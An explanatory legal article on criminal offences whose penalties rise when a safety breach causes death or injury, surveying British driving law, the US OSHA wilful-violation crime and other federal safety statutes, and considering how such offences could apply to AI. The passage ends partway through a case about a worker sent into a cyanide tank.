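# Safety offences that carry heavier penalties when someone is killed or injured, and their use for AI

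## How a criminal law can punish both a safety breach and the harm that follows

Some criminal laws punish a breach of safety rules more heavily when it causes death or serious injury, and some make the breach a crime only then. These laws cover areas including workplaces, roads and the sale of drugs. Each creates a harm-aggravated offence, which combines a base breach (the unsafe or unlawful conduct) with a resulting harm (the death, injury or loss that changes the penalty). Legislators could write such an offence for artificial intelligence. A company that skipped a required safety test would face a modest penalty if nothing went wrong and a heavy one if the untested system killed someone. How well this would work depends largely on choices that lawmakers have already faced in older fields, above all where in the law to put the harm.

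### Conduct, danger and result

British road traffic law has examples of nearly every type of offence. *Automated Vehicles* is a consultation by two law-reform bodies, the Law Commission and the Scottish Law Commission, on how to regulate self-driving cars. Its background papers list 71 road traffic offences, not counting those for lorries and tractors.

A conduct offence is complete when someone does the forbidden act, whether or not harm follows. Driving without insurance is an example. It is also a strict liability offence, meaning the prosecution does not have to prove fault, so a driver commits it even if their policy lapsed because the reminder went to an old address.

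An endangerment offence is a crime of creating a danger, whether or not anyone is hurt. In Britain, for example, it is a crime to use a car on the road when its condition might cause injury, or to tamper with a traffic sign when the danger would be obvious to any reasonable person.

Other crimes require a result. In English law, a man who punches another in a quarrel commits manslaughter if the victim falls, hits his head and dies, but assault if the victim is only bruised. The Law Commission and Scottish Law Commission divide another such crime, aggravated vehicle-taking, into conduct (taking a vehicle), a circumstance (having no authority to take it) and a result (for instance, an accident that injures someone). Each of these is an element, a fact that the prosecution must prove beyond reasonable doubt to get a conviction.

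A single offence can cover both causing harm and creating a risk of it. Section 3ZA of Britain's Computer Misuse Act 1990 applies to unauthorised acts on computers that cause serious damage and to those that only create a significant risk of it.

Most crimes also require a state of mind, and three recur in safety law:

- A person acts wilfully by breaking a rule on purpose, either knowing of the rule or not caring whether there is one.
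- A person acts recklessly by seeing a serious risk and taking it without good reason.
- A person acts negligently by missing a risk that a reasonable person would have noticed.

In a harm-aggravated offence, the required state of mind usually relates to the base breach and not to the harm, so a court can convict people of causing deaths they never foresaw. For example, a man who kills someone with a punch need not have meant to kill, or even have realised that the punch was dangerous, as long as a reasonable person would have recognised a risk of some harm.

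American law also divides crimes into felonies and misdemeanours, which are less serious. In federal law, a felony is a crime with a maximum sentence of more than one year in prison. England abolished the distinction in 1967 and now classifies offences by which court may try them.

### Three places to put the harm

A legislature can use harm as the threshold for criminal liability, so that a breach is a civil matter unless it kills someone. The American crime of wilfully breaking a workplace safety rule and thereby causing an employee's death works this way.

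A criminal law can also make the harm an element of a separate, more serious offence. The breach is already a crime before any harm occurs, and the harm turns it into a different crime with a higher maximum penalty.

A statute can also leave the harm out of the offence and set one range of sentences for the breach. The harm is then a sentencing factor, a fact that the judge weighs after conviction. If the range runs up to five years, a judge might give one year for a breach that hurt nobody and four for a breach that put someone in hospital.

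In the United States the choice has these effects:

| Where the law puts the harm | Who decides whether it happened | Standard of proof | Effect on the maximum sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold for a crime | Jury | Beyond reasonable doubt | From no prison at all to the maximum for the crime |
| Element of a graver offence | Jury | Beyond reasonable doubt | Rises to the maximum for the graver offence |
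| Sentencing factor | Judge | Usually, more likely than not | None |

The constitutional right to a jury generally does not cover petty crimes, those with a maximum sentence of six months or less in prison. A judge may try these alone, but the prosecution must still prove guilt beyond a reasonable doubt.

### Why the American jury must find the harm

Legislatures do not always make clear which place they have chosen, and the choice can add many years to a sentence. In the early 1990s, the federal carjacking law set a maximum of 15 years, or 25 if serious bodily injury resulted, or life if someone died. Nathaniel Jones and two accomplices held up two men in December 1992, and an accomplice's gun left one man with a perforated eardrum and some permanent hearing loss. Neither the indictment nor the jury instructions mentioned injury, and a magistrate told Jones that he faced at most 15 years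 for the carjacking. After the jury convicted him, the trial judge found it more likely than not that serious bodily injury had resulted and imposed 25 years.

In *Jones v. United States* (1999) the US Supreme Court reversed, by five votes to four. The majority read the law as three separate offences, whose elements the prosecution had to charge in the indictment and prove to the jury. The government had argued that injury was only a sentencing factor. The majority reasoned that death would then presumably be one too, so a judge could impose a life sentence on someone the jury had convicted only of a 15-year crime.

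*Jones* interpreted one statute, but a year later the US Supreme Court turned the idea into a constitutional rule in *Apprendi v. New Jersey* (2000). Charles Apprendi had fired several shots into the home of a Black family and pleaded guilty to a firearms offence with a range of 5 to 10 years. A separate New Jersey law raised the range to 10 to 20 years if the judge found it more likely than not that the offender had meant to intimidate someone because of race. The judge found that Apprendi had, and sentenced him to 12 years. The Court held that prosecutors must prove to a jury, beyond reasonable doubt, any fact other than a previous conviction that raises the sentence above the statutory maximum. New Jersey had called racial purpose a sentencing factor, but the Court held that the label made no difference, because the test is whether the finding exposes the defendant to more punishment than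 the jury's verdict allows.

The US Supreme Court considered minimum sentences in *Alleyne v. United States* (2013). Allen Alleyne, a robber, was convicted under a federal gun law that set a minimum of five years for using or carrying a gun in a violent crime and seven for brandishing it. The jury found that he had used or carried a gun but made no finding that anyone had brandished it. The judge then found that the gun had been brandished and imposed seven years. The Court held that a fact which raises the minimum is also an element, because the minimum is as much a part of the penalty as the maximum.

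Chief Justice John Roberts objected in dissent that the verdict already authorised the sentence the judge gave, since the range for using or carrying a gun ran from five years to life. The majority agreed that it did but said this didn't matter, because brandishing had its own sentencing range and was therefore a separate crime. Justice Stephen Breyer cast the fifth vote, though he still thought *Apprendi* was wrong because it ignored an old distinction between the elements of a crime and the facts that bear on the sentence. The US Supreme Court nevertheless applied the rule in 2014 to a drug law that raises the penalty when "death results", and restated it in *Erlinger v. United States* in 2024.

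Under this rule, if an American offence carries a higher maximum sentence when a breach causes death or injury, prosecutors must charge that harm and prove it to a jury. But *Alleyne* also confirmed that judges may find facts themselves when choosing a sentence within the range. A legislature could therefore set one high maximum for the breach and let the judge consider any harm at sentencing, so that prosecutors would not have to prove it to a jury. People whose breaches hurt nobody would then face the high maximum too.

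### One piece of driving, three maximum sentences

British law on dangerous driving makes the harm an element of the offence. The breach is driving that falls far below the standard of a competent and careful driver, when the danger would be obvious to such a driver. If nobody is hurt, the maximum is two years in prison, according to a 2021 paper from the Sentencing Council, the body that writes guidelines for judges in England and Wales. If the same driving seriously injures someone, the maximum is five years, and the Sentencing Council's *Causing serious injury by dangerous driving* (2023) gives a usual range of 26 weeks to five years. If it kills someone, the maximum is life, and the Sentencing Council's *Causing death by dangerous driving* (2023) gives a usual range of 2 to 18 years. The lowest usual sentence for causing a death therefore equals the maximum when nobody is hurt.

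The harm also affects which court can try the case. Magistrates, who sit without a jury, may try a charge of causing serious injury, but only the Crown Court, where a jury decides contested cases, can try a charge of causing death.

Parliament introduced these driving offences in stages over more than a century. It made reckless driving a crime in 1903 and added an offence of causing death by reckless or dangerous driving in 1956. It did not add one for causing serious injury until 2012, so for more than half a century dangerous drivers faced a more serious charge if they killed someone, but not if they left a victim paralysed. The maximum sentence for causing death was 14 years until June 2022. In a 2016 government consultation, 70% of respondents favoured raising it to life. Lawyers and philosophers dispute whether luck should affect punishment in this way.

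Aggravated vehicle-taking, the offence for people who take a car without permission, requires much less serious harm. Any injury is enough, however slight, and so is damage to property, including the car itself. The maximum sentence is higher if someone dies, and Parliament increased that higher maximum from 5 years to 14 in 2003.

Dangerous driving is an easy case for this design because the risk of killing someone is what makes the driving wrong. The breach and the harm are less closely connected when the base breach is a failure of paperwork. In 2006 Parliament created an offence of causing death by driving while uninsured, unlicensed or disqualified, and in 2010 the Court of Appeal held that the quality of the driving was irrelevant to it. An uninsured driver could be guilty of causing a death in a crash that was not his fault at all. The Law Commission and Scottish Law Commission describe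 one case in which the driver had kept to the speed limit and had no chance of avoiding the collision. He learned only afterwards that his insurer had cancelled the policy, after writing to his previous address.

In *R v Hughes* (2013), the UK Supreme Court ruled that an uninsured driver can be convicted of causing a death only if the prosecution can point to something wrong with the driving itself that helped cause it. Hughes was uninsured but driving faultlessly when he collided with a car whose driver was under the influence of heroin and had been driving erratically for some time. The other driver died. One argument for convicting Hughes came from the Home Office, which had said in 2005 that taking a car onto the road at all while disqualified is as negligent of other people's safety as driving badly. The court replied that even a careless driver is liable for a death only if the carelessness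 contributed to it more than minimally, and that if the two kinds of wrong are equivalent, the same test should apply to both.

The court extended the principle to aggravated vehicle-taking in *R v Taylor* (2016), where a man had borrowed a truck without the owner's consent and hit a scooter on a narrow lane, killing its rider. Lord Sumption wrote that without a requirement of fault, a defendant could go to prison for years because of "an aggravating factor for which he bears no responsibility". Even proof that the driver had drunk more than the legal limit would not be enough, because it would not show that his driving caused the accident.

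The Law Commission and Scottish Law Commission worked out what these rulings would mean for automated vehicles. In their example, someone takes an automated vehicle without permission, and it kills a pedestrian while driving itself. If the taker had sent it somewhere it was not designed to operate, and that caused the death, the aggravated offence applies. If the fault lay entirely with the automated system, the taker is guilty only of taking the vehicle.

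## The American crime of wilfully breaking a workplace safety rule and causing a death

The Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970 is the main federal law on workplace safety in the United States. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) writes detailed rules under the Act, called standards, on matters such as trenches, steelwork and fire exits. Most of the Act's penalties are civil. Its best-known crime, in section 666(e) of title 29 of the US Code, is an employer's wilful violation of a standard when "that violation caused death to any employee".

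A manual for federal prosecutors, the Justice Department's *Willful Violation Of A Safety Standard Which Causes Death To An Employee*, lists four elements:

- The defendant is an employer whose business affects commerce. Using supplies from another state is generally enough.
- The employer violated a specific standard, rule, order or regulation under the Act.
- The violation was wilful.
- The violation caused an employee's death.

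### Without a death there is no crime

An employer who does the same thing faces only a civil penalty if nobody dies. The US Code's *Civil and criminal penalties* (2024) sets the maximum for a wilful violation at $70,000, but the government normally raises such penalties each year with inflation. Erin Gilmore's *2026 OSHA Civil Penalties Update* (2026) gives the current range as $11,823 to $165,514 per violation. The maximum has not changed since 2025, because a government shutdown stopped statisticians from producing the price data needed for the annual increase.

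In *United States v. Ladish Malting Co.* (1998), Judge Frank Easterbrook called death "a condition of criminal liability". He read section 666 as sorting violations into four kinds of rising severity: non-serious, serious, wilful or repeated, and wilful with a death. The employer's knowledge distinguishes a wilful violation from a serious one, and a worker's death makes a wilful violation a crime.

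Even then, a criminal charge is not automatic. OSHA has to refer the case to the Justice Department, and it often deals with deaths through civil penalties. In March 2026, workers for a Florida contractor, T & T Pipeline, were replacing a drill bit when the pipe stem began to rotate and killed one of them. OSHA cited the company for a wilful violation, according to *Pipeline Fatality Brings Safety Fines* (2026) on the trade site ISSSource. The proposed penalty was $165,514, according to *OSHA Cites Pipeline Contractor After Fatal Drilling Incident* (2026) in the magazine Occupational Health & Safety. That is the most OSHA can seek for one wilful violation, whether or not anyone dies.

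### Injuries, bystanders and dangers without a rule

A wilful violation that leaves a worker paralysed is not a crime under section 666(e). British driving law also had no separate offence of causing serious injury by dangerous driving until 2012, but dangerous driving was already a crime in itself.

Under section 666, it is also a crime to knowingly make a false statement in a safety record that the Act requires, or to give someone unauthorised advance notice of an inspection, even if no one is harmed. The maximum penalty in the text for a false record is six months in prison and a $10,000 fine, the same as for a first offence of wilfully breaking a safety rule and causing a death.

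The person who dies must also be an employee, though not necessarily the defendant's. In 1993, part of the steel frame of a new post office in Chicago collapsed and killed two ironworkers. One worked for Pitt-Des Moines, which was putting up the steel, and the other for a different contractor. Judge Joel Flaum, in *United States v. Pitt-Des Moines, Inc.* (1999), upheld the company's conviction for both deaths because the statute refers to "any employee". He added that the crime does not cover the deaths of passers-by.

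*United States v. MYR Group, Inc.* (2004) limited the offence further. MYR Group helped to train the workers of a subsidiary that repaired power lines, and two of them died of electric shocks. Prosecutors argued that the statute required only that MYR be an employer and that the dead men be employees, whether or not they worked for MYR. Judge Richard Posner rejected this argument, writing that it would make a firm liable under the Act for selling a coffee shop a defective espresso machine that exploded and scalded a waiter. None of MYR's own employees worked on the lines, so the court upheld the dismissal of the charges. By the same reasoning, a company that supplied a dangerous AI system to someone else's workplace would probably not commit this crime if the system killed a worker there.

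Finally, the crime does not cover breaches of the Act's general duty clause. The clause requires employers to protect their employees from recognised hazards that are likely to cause death or serious physical harm, even if no standard deals with them. An employer who wilfully breaches it can face a civil penalty, but section 666(e) covers only standards and other specific rules. Eric Conn's 2016 paper for the Washington Legal Foundation therefore lists the violation of a specific standard as a separate element prosecutors must prove. If OSHA has not written a rule about a danger, an employer can knowingly expose workers to it and commit no crime under this section when one of them dies. This limit would matter most in a new industry such as AI, where regulators have had little time to write specific rules.

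### What the employer has to know

An employer can commit a wilful violation without wishing to hurt anyone. In the *Ladish* case, a worker fell to his death when a rickety fire escape platform collapsed. The magistrate judge told the jury that it could convict the company if it "should have known" of the danger. The jury convicted the company, and the judge fined it $450,000. The Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Illinois, Indiana and Wisconsin, ordered a new trial. Easterbrook wrote that an employer must actually know both the essential facts and the legal requirement. An employer who should have known of a serious danger, but did not, already commits a "serious" violation, so a wilful one must involve more.

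Prosecutors can prove this knowledge indirectly, such as by showing that a manager suspected a danger and avoided finding out more. A good safety record is not a defence. Easterbrook wrote that obeying the law 99.99% of the time does not excuse breaking it the other 0.01%.

An employer can escape conviction by showing that it relied on a reasonable interpretation of the rule, but this is hard after a clear warning. At the Chicago post office, the rule required two bolts in each beam connection, but Pitt-Des Moines often used only one. Its general manager suggested that one of its stronger bolts was equivalent to two ordinary ones. The Postal Service's representative replied that OSHA disagreed, and in April 1993 the general contractor sent a formal notice that the work did not comply. The company apparently never changed its practice. The steel collapsed that November, and a jury found the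 violation wilful.

Other courts define "wilfully" differently. In 1975 the Tenth Circuit approved an instruction under which an employer acts wilfully if it "intentionally disregards the standard or is plainly indifferent to its requirement". The Justice Department argues in its manual that a company therefore cannot leave its supervisors ignorant of the rules and then plead ignorance itself. Easterbrook doubted that the definitions differ much in substance. But plain indifference looks easier to prove against a company that never looked up the rules.

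A company knows things only through people, so courts also need a rule about whose knowledge counts. In *Ladish*, the Seventh Circuit held that a company knows what its employees with responsibility for safety know, whether or not they are supervisors. Their knowledge still counts after they leave, as long as a memo recording the danger still exists. An employer who learns that a platform is unsafe and doesn't repair it can therefore be guilty if the platform collapses six years later, even if all the managers have changed.

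Prosecutors tried to go back much further in the case of L.E. Myers, MYR's subsidiary. In December 1999 an apprentice, Blake Lane, died on an electricity tower after touching a type of wire that normally carries no current. The company said it had not known that any such wires were live. Prosecutors tried to prove that it had known by pointing to a repair made by a company crew in October 1970. The trial judge told the jury that whatever employees learned about their work was the company's knowledge. The jury convicted, but Judge Diane Sykes ordered a new trial in *United States v. L.E. Myers Company* (2009). She wrote that an employee's knowledge of a hazard counts as the company's only if that employee was responsible for reporting it.

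### Who counts as the employer

The Act defines an employer as anyone who has employees and whose business affects commerce. The employer is usually a company, which cannot go to prison, so prosecutors have tried to charge managers as well.

Patrick Doig managed the construction of a sewer tunnel in Milwaukee, where an explosion killed three workers in November 1988. A jury convicted his employer, the S.A. Healy Company. The government accepted that Doig was not an employer but charged him with aiding and abetting the company. Under a general federal rule, anyone who helps commit a crime can be punished as if they had committed it.

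Chief Judge William Bauer held in *United States v. Doig* (1991) that the general rule did not apply, because Congress had placed the burden of workplace safety on employers. Other parts of section 666 refer to "any person" or "whoever", but the part creating this crime refers only to "any employer". The government argued that Healy had broken the law through Doig, which Bauer thought illogical because Doig would then have been helping himself commit the crime.

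The government objected that the decision would leave only sole proprietors and partners at risk of prison and so weaken the law as a deterrent. Bauer replied that prosecutions were rare anyway, that company officers and directors might count as employers, and that Congress could change the law if it wanted a stronger deterrent. He added that states could still prosecute employees who killed a co-worker through recklessness or criminal negligence.

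The Fifth Circuit followed *Doig* a year later in *United States v. Shear* (1992), an opinion by Judge William Garwood. The court reversed the conviction of Bruce Shear, the superintendent at a Texas site where an unsupported trench collapsed and killed a worker. Shear had authority to make decisions for the company on site, but he was not an officer, director or shareholder.

Officers are at risk mainly when they are hard to distinguish from the company. In *United States v. Cusack* (1992), a federal court in New Jersey said that an officer's role might be "so pervasive and total" that the officer was in effect the corporation. Conn wrote that courts treat individuals as employers only in extremely rare circumstances. One owner who went to prison was Finbar O'Neill of OneKey LLC, a New Jersey construction company, after a retaining wall collapsed and killed a worker. He pleaded guilty and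 was sentenced to three months in 2023, according to NASP's *Business Owner Gets Prison Time for Employee Death*. A manager at a large company is usually not guilty of anything under section 666(e), even though the manager's knowledge can make the company guilty.

### Six months in prison and a $500,000 fine

Section 666(e) sets maximum penalties of six months in prison and a $10,000 fine. These rise to one year and $20,000 for a violation committed after a first conviction.

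The real maximum fine is much higher because of section 3571 of title 18, a general law on federal fines. It lets a court use the greatest of several maximums, including one for a misdemeanour "resulting in death". That maximum is $250,000 for an individual, according to the US Code's *Sentence of fine* (2011), and $500,000 for an organisation, according to the 2012 edition of the US Code. For a misdemeanour of the same class that does not result in death, the maximums are $5,000 and $10,000.

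A death therefore turns the violation into a crime and also multiplies the maximum fine for a company by 50. Without section 3571, the maximum fine for a company's first conviction would be $10,000, which is less than the maximum civil penalty of $165,514 for the same wilful violation when nobody is hurt.

Even $500,000 is about three times the maximum civil penalty for one wilful violation, so a company with four such violations could owe more than that in civil penalties. Criminal fines can also add up when several people die. Pitt-Des Moines was convicted on one count for each ironworker killed and had to pay $1 million.

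The federal Sentencing Guidelines recommend a range of sentences for most federal crimes, but they do not apply to Class B misdemeanours, which are crimes with a maximum prison term of more than 30 days and up to six months (US Sentencing Commission, *Class B or C Misdemeanors and Infractions*, 2012). A first offence under section 666(e) is a Class B misdemeanour, so the judge may choose any sentence up to the maximum without calculating a range. A repeat offence carries up to a year, so it is not excluded from the Guidelines.

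Recent sentences have varied a good deal. Fabcon Precast, a concrete company, pleaded guilty after a pneumatic door on a mixer closed on a worker's head and killed him. The handle of a valve that should have cut the door's power had broken off months before, and nobody had replaced it, according to Plant Services' *Fabcon Precast pleads guilty to willfully violating OSHA safety rule*. The company received the maximum $500,000 fine and two years' probation, according to Claims Journal's *Company Fined, Sentenced for Violating OSHA Rule Leading to Worker's Death* (2025). John Oliveira & Sons, a Massachusetts concrete company, received 18 months' probation in May 2026 over a 2023 death. The court later ordered it to pay $115,000 in restitution, according to the Justice Department's *Massachusetts Company Sentenced for Violating OSHA Rule Leading to Worker's Death* (2026).

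### The death of Eric Roach

One prosecution shows how all four elements apply. Eric Roach, a 22-year-old ironworker, was helping to build a warehouse in Kansas City in 2014 for DNRB, a company that traded as Fastrack Erectors. Before work began, DNRB promised that anyone working more than six feet up would always be tied to the structure. On their first day, Roach and his partner, Ryan Oden, asked the foreman, Bob Wiechens, for equipment to tie themselves on. Wiechens told Oden there was none and they were not going to get any.

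On 24 July, the two men guided a bundle of roof decking into place and walked back along a steel truss. The trusses were nine inches wide, according to the Justice Department's *Company Convicted of OSHA Violation That Caused Worker's Death at KC Jobsite* (2017). Roach was wearing a harness, but he had not attached it to anything. He fell 36 feet onto concrete and died the next day. Nobody saw him fall, and the cause is unknown.

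DNRB chose a trial without a jury, and the US District Court for the Western District of Missouri found it guilty in *United States v. DNRB, Inc.* (2017). Judge Raymond Gruender wrote the Eighth Circuit's opinion upholding the conviction, *United States v. DNRB, Inc.* (2018).

**Employer.** DNRB argued that prosecutors had not proved it employed Roach, who came to the job through a union, or that it did business across state lines. The trial judge found both arguments meritless. An OSHA investigator had identified DNRB as Roach's employer, other ironworkers on the site said they worked for DNRB, and the company had taken jobs in five other states.

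**Standard.** One OSHA rule required employers to protect steelworkers from falls above 15 feet, and another required this above 30 feet for workers in Roach's job. DNRB argued on appeal that it had complied because Roach had a harness. Gruender answered that the rules require employers to protect their workers, which an unattached harness does not do.

**Wilfulness.** OSHA had cited DNRB before for breaking one of these rules, so the company knew about that rule. Wiechens said he had not known that Roach was working without protection. The trial judge did not believe him, because several witnesses had seen Roach working that way and a crane operator had warned Wiechens. The court treated the foreman's knowledge as the company's. It also allowed evidence of DNRB's safety violations in 2007 and 2015, which suggested that its failure to protect Roach was no accident. DNRB pointed to its commitment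 to safety, but the trial judge called that commitment "illusory" with regard to falls on this site.

**Causation.** The prosecution had to prove that the violation was a but-for cause of the death, meaning that Roach would have lived without it, and a proximate cause, which usually depends on whether the death was foreseeable. The Supreme Court had set out this two-part test in a drug case, *Burrage v. United States* (2014). The District Court found that Roach would have used proper equipment if DNRB had supplied it, since he had asked for it, and certainly if Wiechens had insisted. He would then have fallen no more than six feet. The judge did not need to know why Roach lost his footing. He also found that a fatal fall was a foreseeable result of letting someone work at that height without protection.

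DNRB had closed by the time it was sentenced, and a report prepared for the court said it could not pay a fine. The judge still imposed the maximum of $500,000. He noted that the company had reportedly paid its lawyers large sums, and said he was "hoping they have some more corporate formalities left to pay". The Eighth Circuit upheld the fine. Because the Guidelines did not apply, it asked only whether the fine was within the legal maximum and not "plainly unreasonable".

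## Other American laws that raise the penalty when a breach does harm

Other American safety laws make a serious breach a crime even if it hurts nobody. Many of them raise the maximum penalty if someone is injured or dies. These laws differ in which injuries count, how closely the breach must be tied to the injury, and whether the offender must have been aware of the risk.

### Mines, where nobody has to die

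A mine operator who wilfully breaks a mandatory safety standard commits a crime whether or not anyone is harmed. The U.S. Code's *Penalties* section for mines allows up to one year in prison and a $250,000 fine for a first conviction, and up to five years and $500,000 for a later one. Congress raised both fines tenfold in 2006. Under the general workplace safety law, a wilful breach is a crime only if an employee dies.

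The mining law also covers managers. Any director, officer or agent who knowingly authorises, orders or carries out a company's violation faces the same penalties as the company's owner would. The argument that freed Patrick Doig, the tunnel manager in Milwaukee, would therefore have failed under this law.

Harm does matter to one of the civil penalties. An operator who recklessly or repeatedly fails to fix a known violation can owe a larger sum, up to $220,000 in the statute's text, if the violation caused death or serious injury or "reasonably could have been expected to cause" it. The operator can therefore owe the larger sum even if no one was hurt.

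The best-known prosecution under the mining law followed an explosion in April 2010 that killed 29 miners at Upper Big Branch, a coal mine in West Virginia owned by Massey Energy. In December 2015 a jury convicted Don Blankenship, Massey's former chief executive, of conspiring to wilfully break mine safety standards. It acquitted him of more serious charges about false statements to investors. The judge sentenced him to a year in prison and a $250,000 fine, the most the law allowed, and an appeals court upheld the conviction in 2017.

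Blankenship would have faced the same maximum of one year in prison if the mine had never exploded and killed 29 people. But prosecutors did not have to prove that the violations caused the explosion, a point the defence could have contested. The same law sets a longer maximum sentence, five years, for a false statement in a mine's safety records than for the safety violation itself.

### Laws that escalate

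The table compares the mining law with seven others. The prison terms are the maximums for a first offence.

| Law | Base breach | Crime without harm? | Harm that counts | Causal words | State of mind required about the harm | Maximum prison term |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mine safety, 30 U.S.C. § 820(d) | Wilfully breaking a safety standard | Yes | None | None | None | 1 year |
| Hazardous-materials transport, 49 U.S.C. § 5124 | Wilfully or recklessly breaking a transport rule | Yes | Death or any bodily injury, from a release of the material | "results in" | None stated | 5 years; 10 with harm |
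| Aircraft parts, 18 U.S.C. § 38 | Fraud about a part | Yes | Serious injury or death | "proximate cause" of a failure that "results in" harm | None stated | 10 years; 15 if installed; 20 for serious injury; life for death |
| Computer damage, 18 U.S.C. § 1030(c)(4) | Sending code to damage a computer on purpose | Yes | Serious injury or death, and a list of lesser harms | "causes" | For serious injury or death: knowledge, recklessness or an attempt | 1 year; 10 for lesser harms; 20 for serious injury; life for death |
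| Drones, 18 U.S.C. § 39B | Recklessly endangering an aircraft with people aboard | Yes | Serious injury or death | "causes" | None stated | 1 year; 10 with harm |
| Vehicle defects, 49 U.S.C. § 30170 | Misleading the regulator about a defect | Yes, under a general law on false statements | Death or serious injury from the defect | "have caused" | None stated separately | 5 years; 15 with harm |
| Drugs, 21 U.S.C. § 333(b)(7) | Knowingly and intentionally adulterating a drug | Yes | A reasonable probability of death or serious illness | "probability of causing" | None stated | 1 year, or 3 with intent to defraud; 20 with the probability |
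| California workplaces, Labor Code §§ 6423 and 6425 | Breaking a safety standard | Yes, if the violation is serious | Death, or permanent or prolonged impairment, of an employee | "caused" | None stated | 6 months; 3 years if wilful and with harm |

The hazardous materials law is the simplest of the laws that raise the penalty for harm. Until 2005 it had a single maximum of five years in prison. Congress then extended the crime to reckless violations and added a ten-year maximum for violations involving a release that causes death or injury. The law covers injury to "any person", so passers-by count, unlike under the workplace law. Even a minor injury is enough. A shipper whose badly packed acid burns a colleague's hand faces the same maximum as one whose cargo kills a family. But the maximum stays at five years if no material escapes, as when a truck carrying illegally packed chemicals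 hits a pedestrian and nothing leaks.

The U.S. Code sets more penalty levels for fraud involving aircraft parts. A dealer who sells a worn-out bolt with a forged quality certificate faces up to 10 years in prison if the bolt is not installed in an aircraft, and up to 15 if it is. If the installed bolt fails and seriously injures someone, the maximum rises to 20 years, and if it kills someone, to life. Serious injury or death also doubles an organisation's maximum fine, from $10 million to $20 million.

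The penalty rises from 10 years to 15 when the part reaches a place where it could do harm, even if it does none. Prosecutors can prove this from maintenance records. The last two steps are harder to prove, because prosecutors must show that the part did not work as the dealer had represented, that this was the proximate cause of a malfunction, and that the malfunction caused the injury. If a pilot's mistake causes the crash, the forged certificate still carries only 15 years.

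### Computer attacks and the offender's awareness of harm

The computer law is the only one in the table that spells out a separate state of mind for the most serious harm. Someone who sends a program or command and so intentionally damages a computer without permission faces up to one year. The maximum rises to ten years if the attack causes any of several lesser harms. The U.S. Code lists these as:

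- losses of at least $5,000 within a year
- actual or potential interference with someone's medical care
- physical injury
- a threat to public health or safety
- damage to a federal computer used for justice, defence or national security
- damage to ten or more computers within a year.

Some of these are dangers rather than injuries. The two highest maximums, 20 years and life, apply only if the attacker knowingly or recklessly causes serious injury or death, or attempts to. So if an attack shuts down a hospital's computers and a patient dies, the attacker faces life only if he knew that someone might die or ignored a risk he was aware of. Otherwise the maximum is ten years. This avoids the unfairness that Lord Sumption saw in punishing a driver for a death that was not his fault. Because attempts count, an attacker who tries to kill someone and fails also faces life, even if nobody is hurt.

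The law targets attackers, not the makers of unsafe software. A developer who carelessly releases a dangerous program has not intentionally damaged anyone's computer. Victims can sue under the same section, but not for negligent software design.

The drone law also distinguishes between states of mind, but it applies them to the base breach. That breach is an endangerment offence, committed by interfering with an aircraft that has people aboard in a way that creates an immediate danger to them. It carries up to a year in prison. If the interference causes serious injury or death, the maximum rises to ten years for a reckless operator and to life for a knowing one.

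### Lying about a defect that has already killed

The vehicle-defects law differs from most of these laws because the harm comes before the breach. Lying to a federal agency carries a maximum sentence of five years in prison. In 2000, after a series of fatal tyre failures, Congress raised the maximum to 15 years for anyone who lies or withholds information in reports to the vehicle safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), specifically intending to mislead the agency about defects that "have caused death or serious bodily injury".

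Prosecutors therefore need to prove only that the defect killed someone, not that the lie did. But the higher maximum does not apply to a company that conceals a defect before the first serious crash, when an honest report could save the most lives. Under a safe harbour in the U.S. Code's *Criminal Penalties* for vehicle defects, someone who did not know that the violation would lead to a fatal or serious accident can also avoid punishment by correcting the report within a reasonable time.

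Prosecutors had apparently never used this law by 2021, despite several scandals that seemed to fit it. In 2014 the Justice Department charged Toyota with wire fraud over its statements about cars that accelerated unexpectedly. Wire fraud is a general crime of using electronic communications to deceive people for money, and Autoblog (2014) remarked that the department had ignored the law written for such cases. Toyota paid $1.2 billion under a deferred prosecution agreement, in which prosecutors file a charge and later drop it if the company keeps to the agreement's terms.

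General Motors looked like a stronger case. Its faulty ignition switches could cut a car's power and disable the airbags, and by May 2015 the administrator of its compensation fund had acknowledged 104 deaths. Steinzor (2015), in *(Still) "Unsafe at Any Speed"*, called failure to report the defect "the first and most obvious charge". In September 2015, prosecutors charged the company with wire fraud and with concealing facts from the regulator under the general law on false statements. That law is the base offence, and they did not charge the version that carries a higher penalty for deaths. General Motors paid $900 million and received a deferred prosecution agreement.

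Several things probably discourage prosecutors from using the vehicle-defects law. The Attorney General can bring a case under it only if the Secretary of Transportation asks for one. Prosecutors must also prove a specific intention to mislead, which Steinzor thought would be difficult to show for most of the people who had investigated the switch inside the company. Wire fraud carries a higher maximum sentence, 20 years in prison, and takes less work to prosecute because it doesn't require proof that anybody died.

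Federal prosecutors took a similar route with Cruise, a company that ran driverless taxis in San Francisco. In October 2023 one of its cars dragged a pedestrian along the road. According to *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Northern District of California, prosecutors charged the company with giving NHTSA a false record to influence the investigation. Cruise agreed to pay $500,000 and received a deferred prosecution agreement. The offence of obstructing an investigation with a false record does not depend on how badly the pedestrian was hurt.

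The vehicle law also has a larger gap. Steinzor points out that its criminal penalties cover only failures to tell the regulator about a defect, not other conduct that harms motorists. A manufacturer that knowingly sells a deadly car but reports the defect honestly has not committed this crime.

### Raising the penalty for danger alone

In 2012 Congress took another approach, setting a penalty of up to 20 years in prison and a $1 million fine for anyone who knowingly and intentionally adulterates a drug, if the drug has a reasonable probability of causing death or serious illness. Selling an adulterated drug is normally a misdemeanour with a maximum of one year in prison, or a felony with a maximum of three years if the seller meant to defraud or mislead.

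Prosecutors can bring this charge as soon as inspectors find a contaminated batch, even if no patient has taken it. If patients have died, prosecutors do not have to show that the drug killed them rather than the illness it was meant to treat. They must still prove how dangerous the drug was, and the law does not define how high a "reasonable" probability is.

Under federal environmental laws, a person who breaks certain rules on hazardous waste or pollution, knowing that this puts someone in imminent danger of death or serious injury, can be sentenced to 15 years in prison even if no one is hurt. *Prosecuting Worker Endangerment* (Uhlmann, 2008) describes a case Uhlmann helped to prosecute that shows how much this differs from the workplace law.

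In August 1996 Allan Elias, who owned a fertiliser plant in Idaho, sent workers into a 25,000-gallon tank to clean out sludge. He had used the tank in a process involving cyanide, and federal inspectors had warned him for years about the danger of confined spaces. The workers asked him for safety equipment and air tests but got neither. Scott Dominguez, who was 20, went in wearing jeans and a T-shirt and collapsed. When firefighters and a doctor asked Elias what was in the tank, he told them there was no cyanide. The next day he forged a safety permit.

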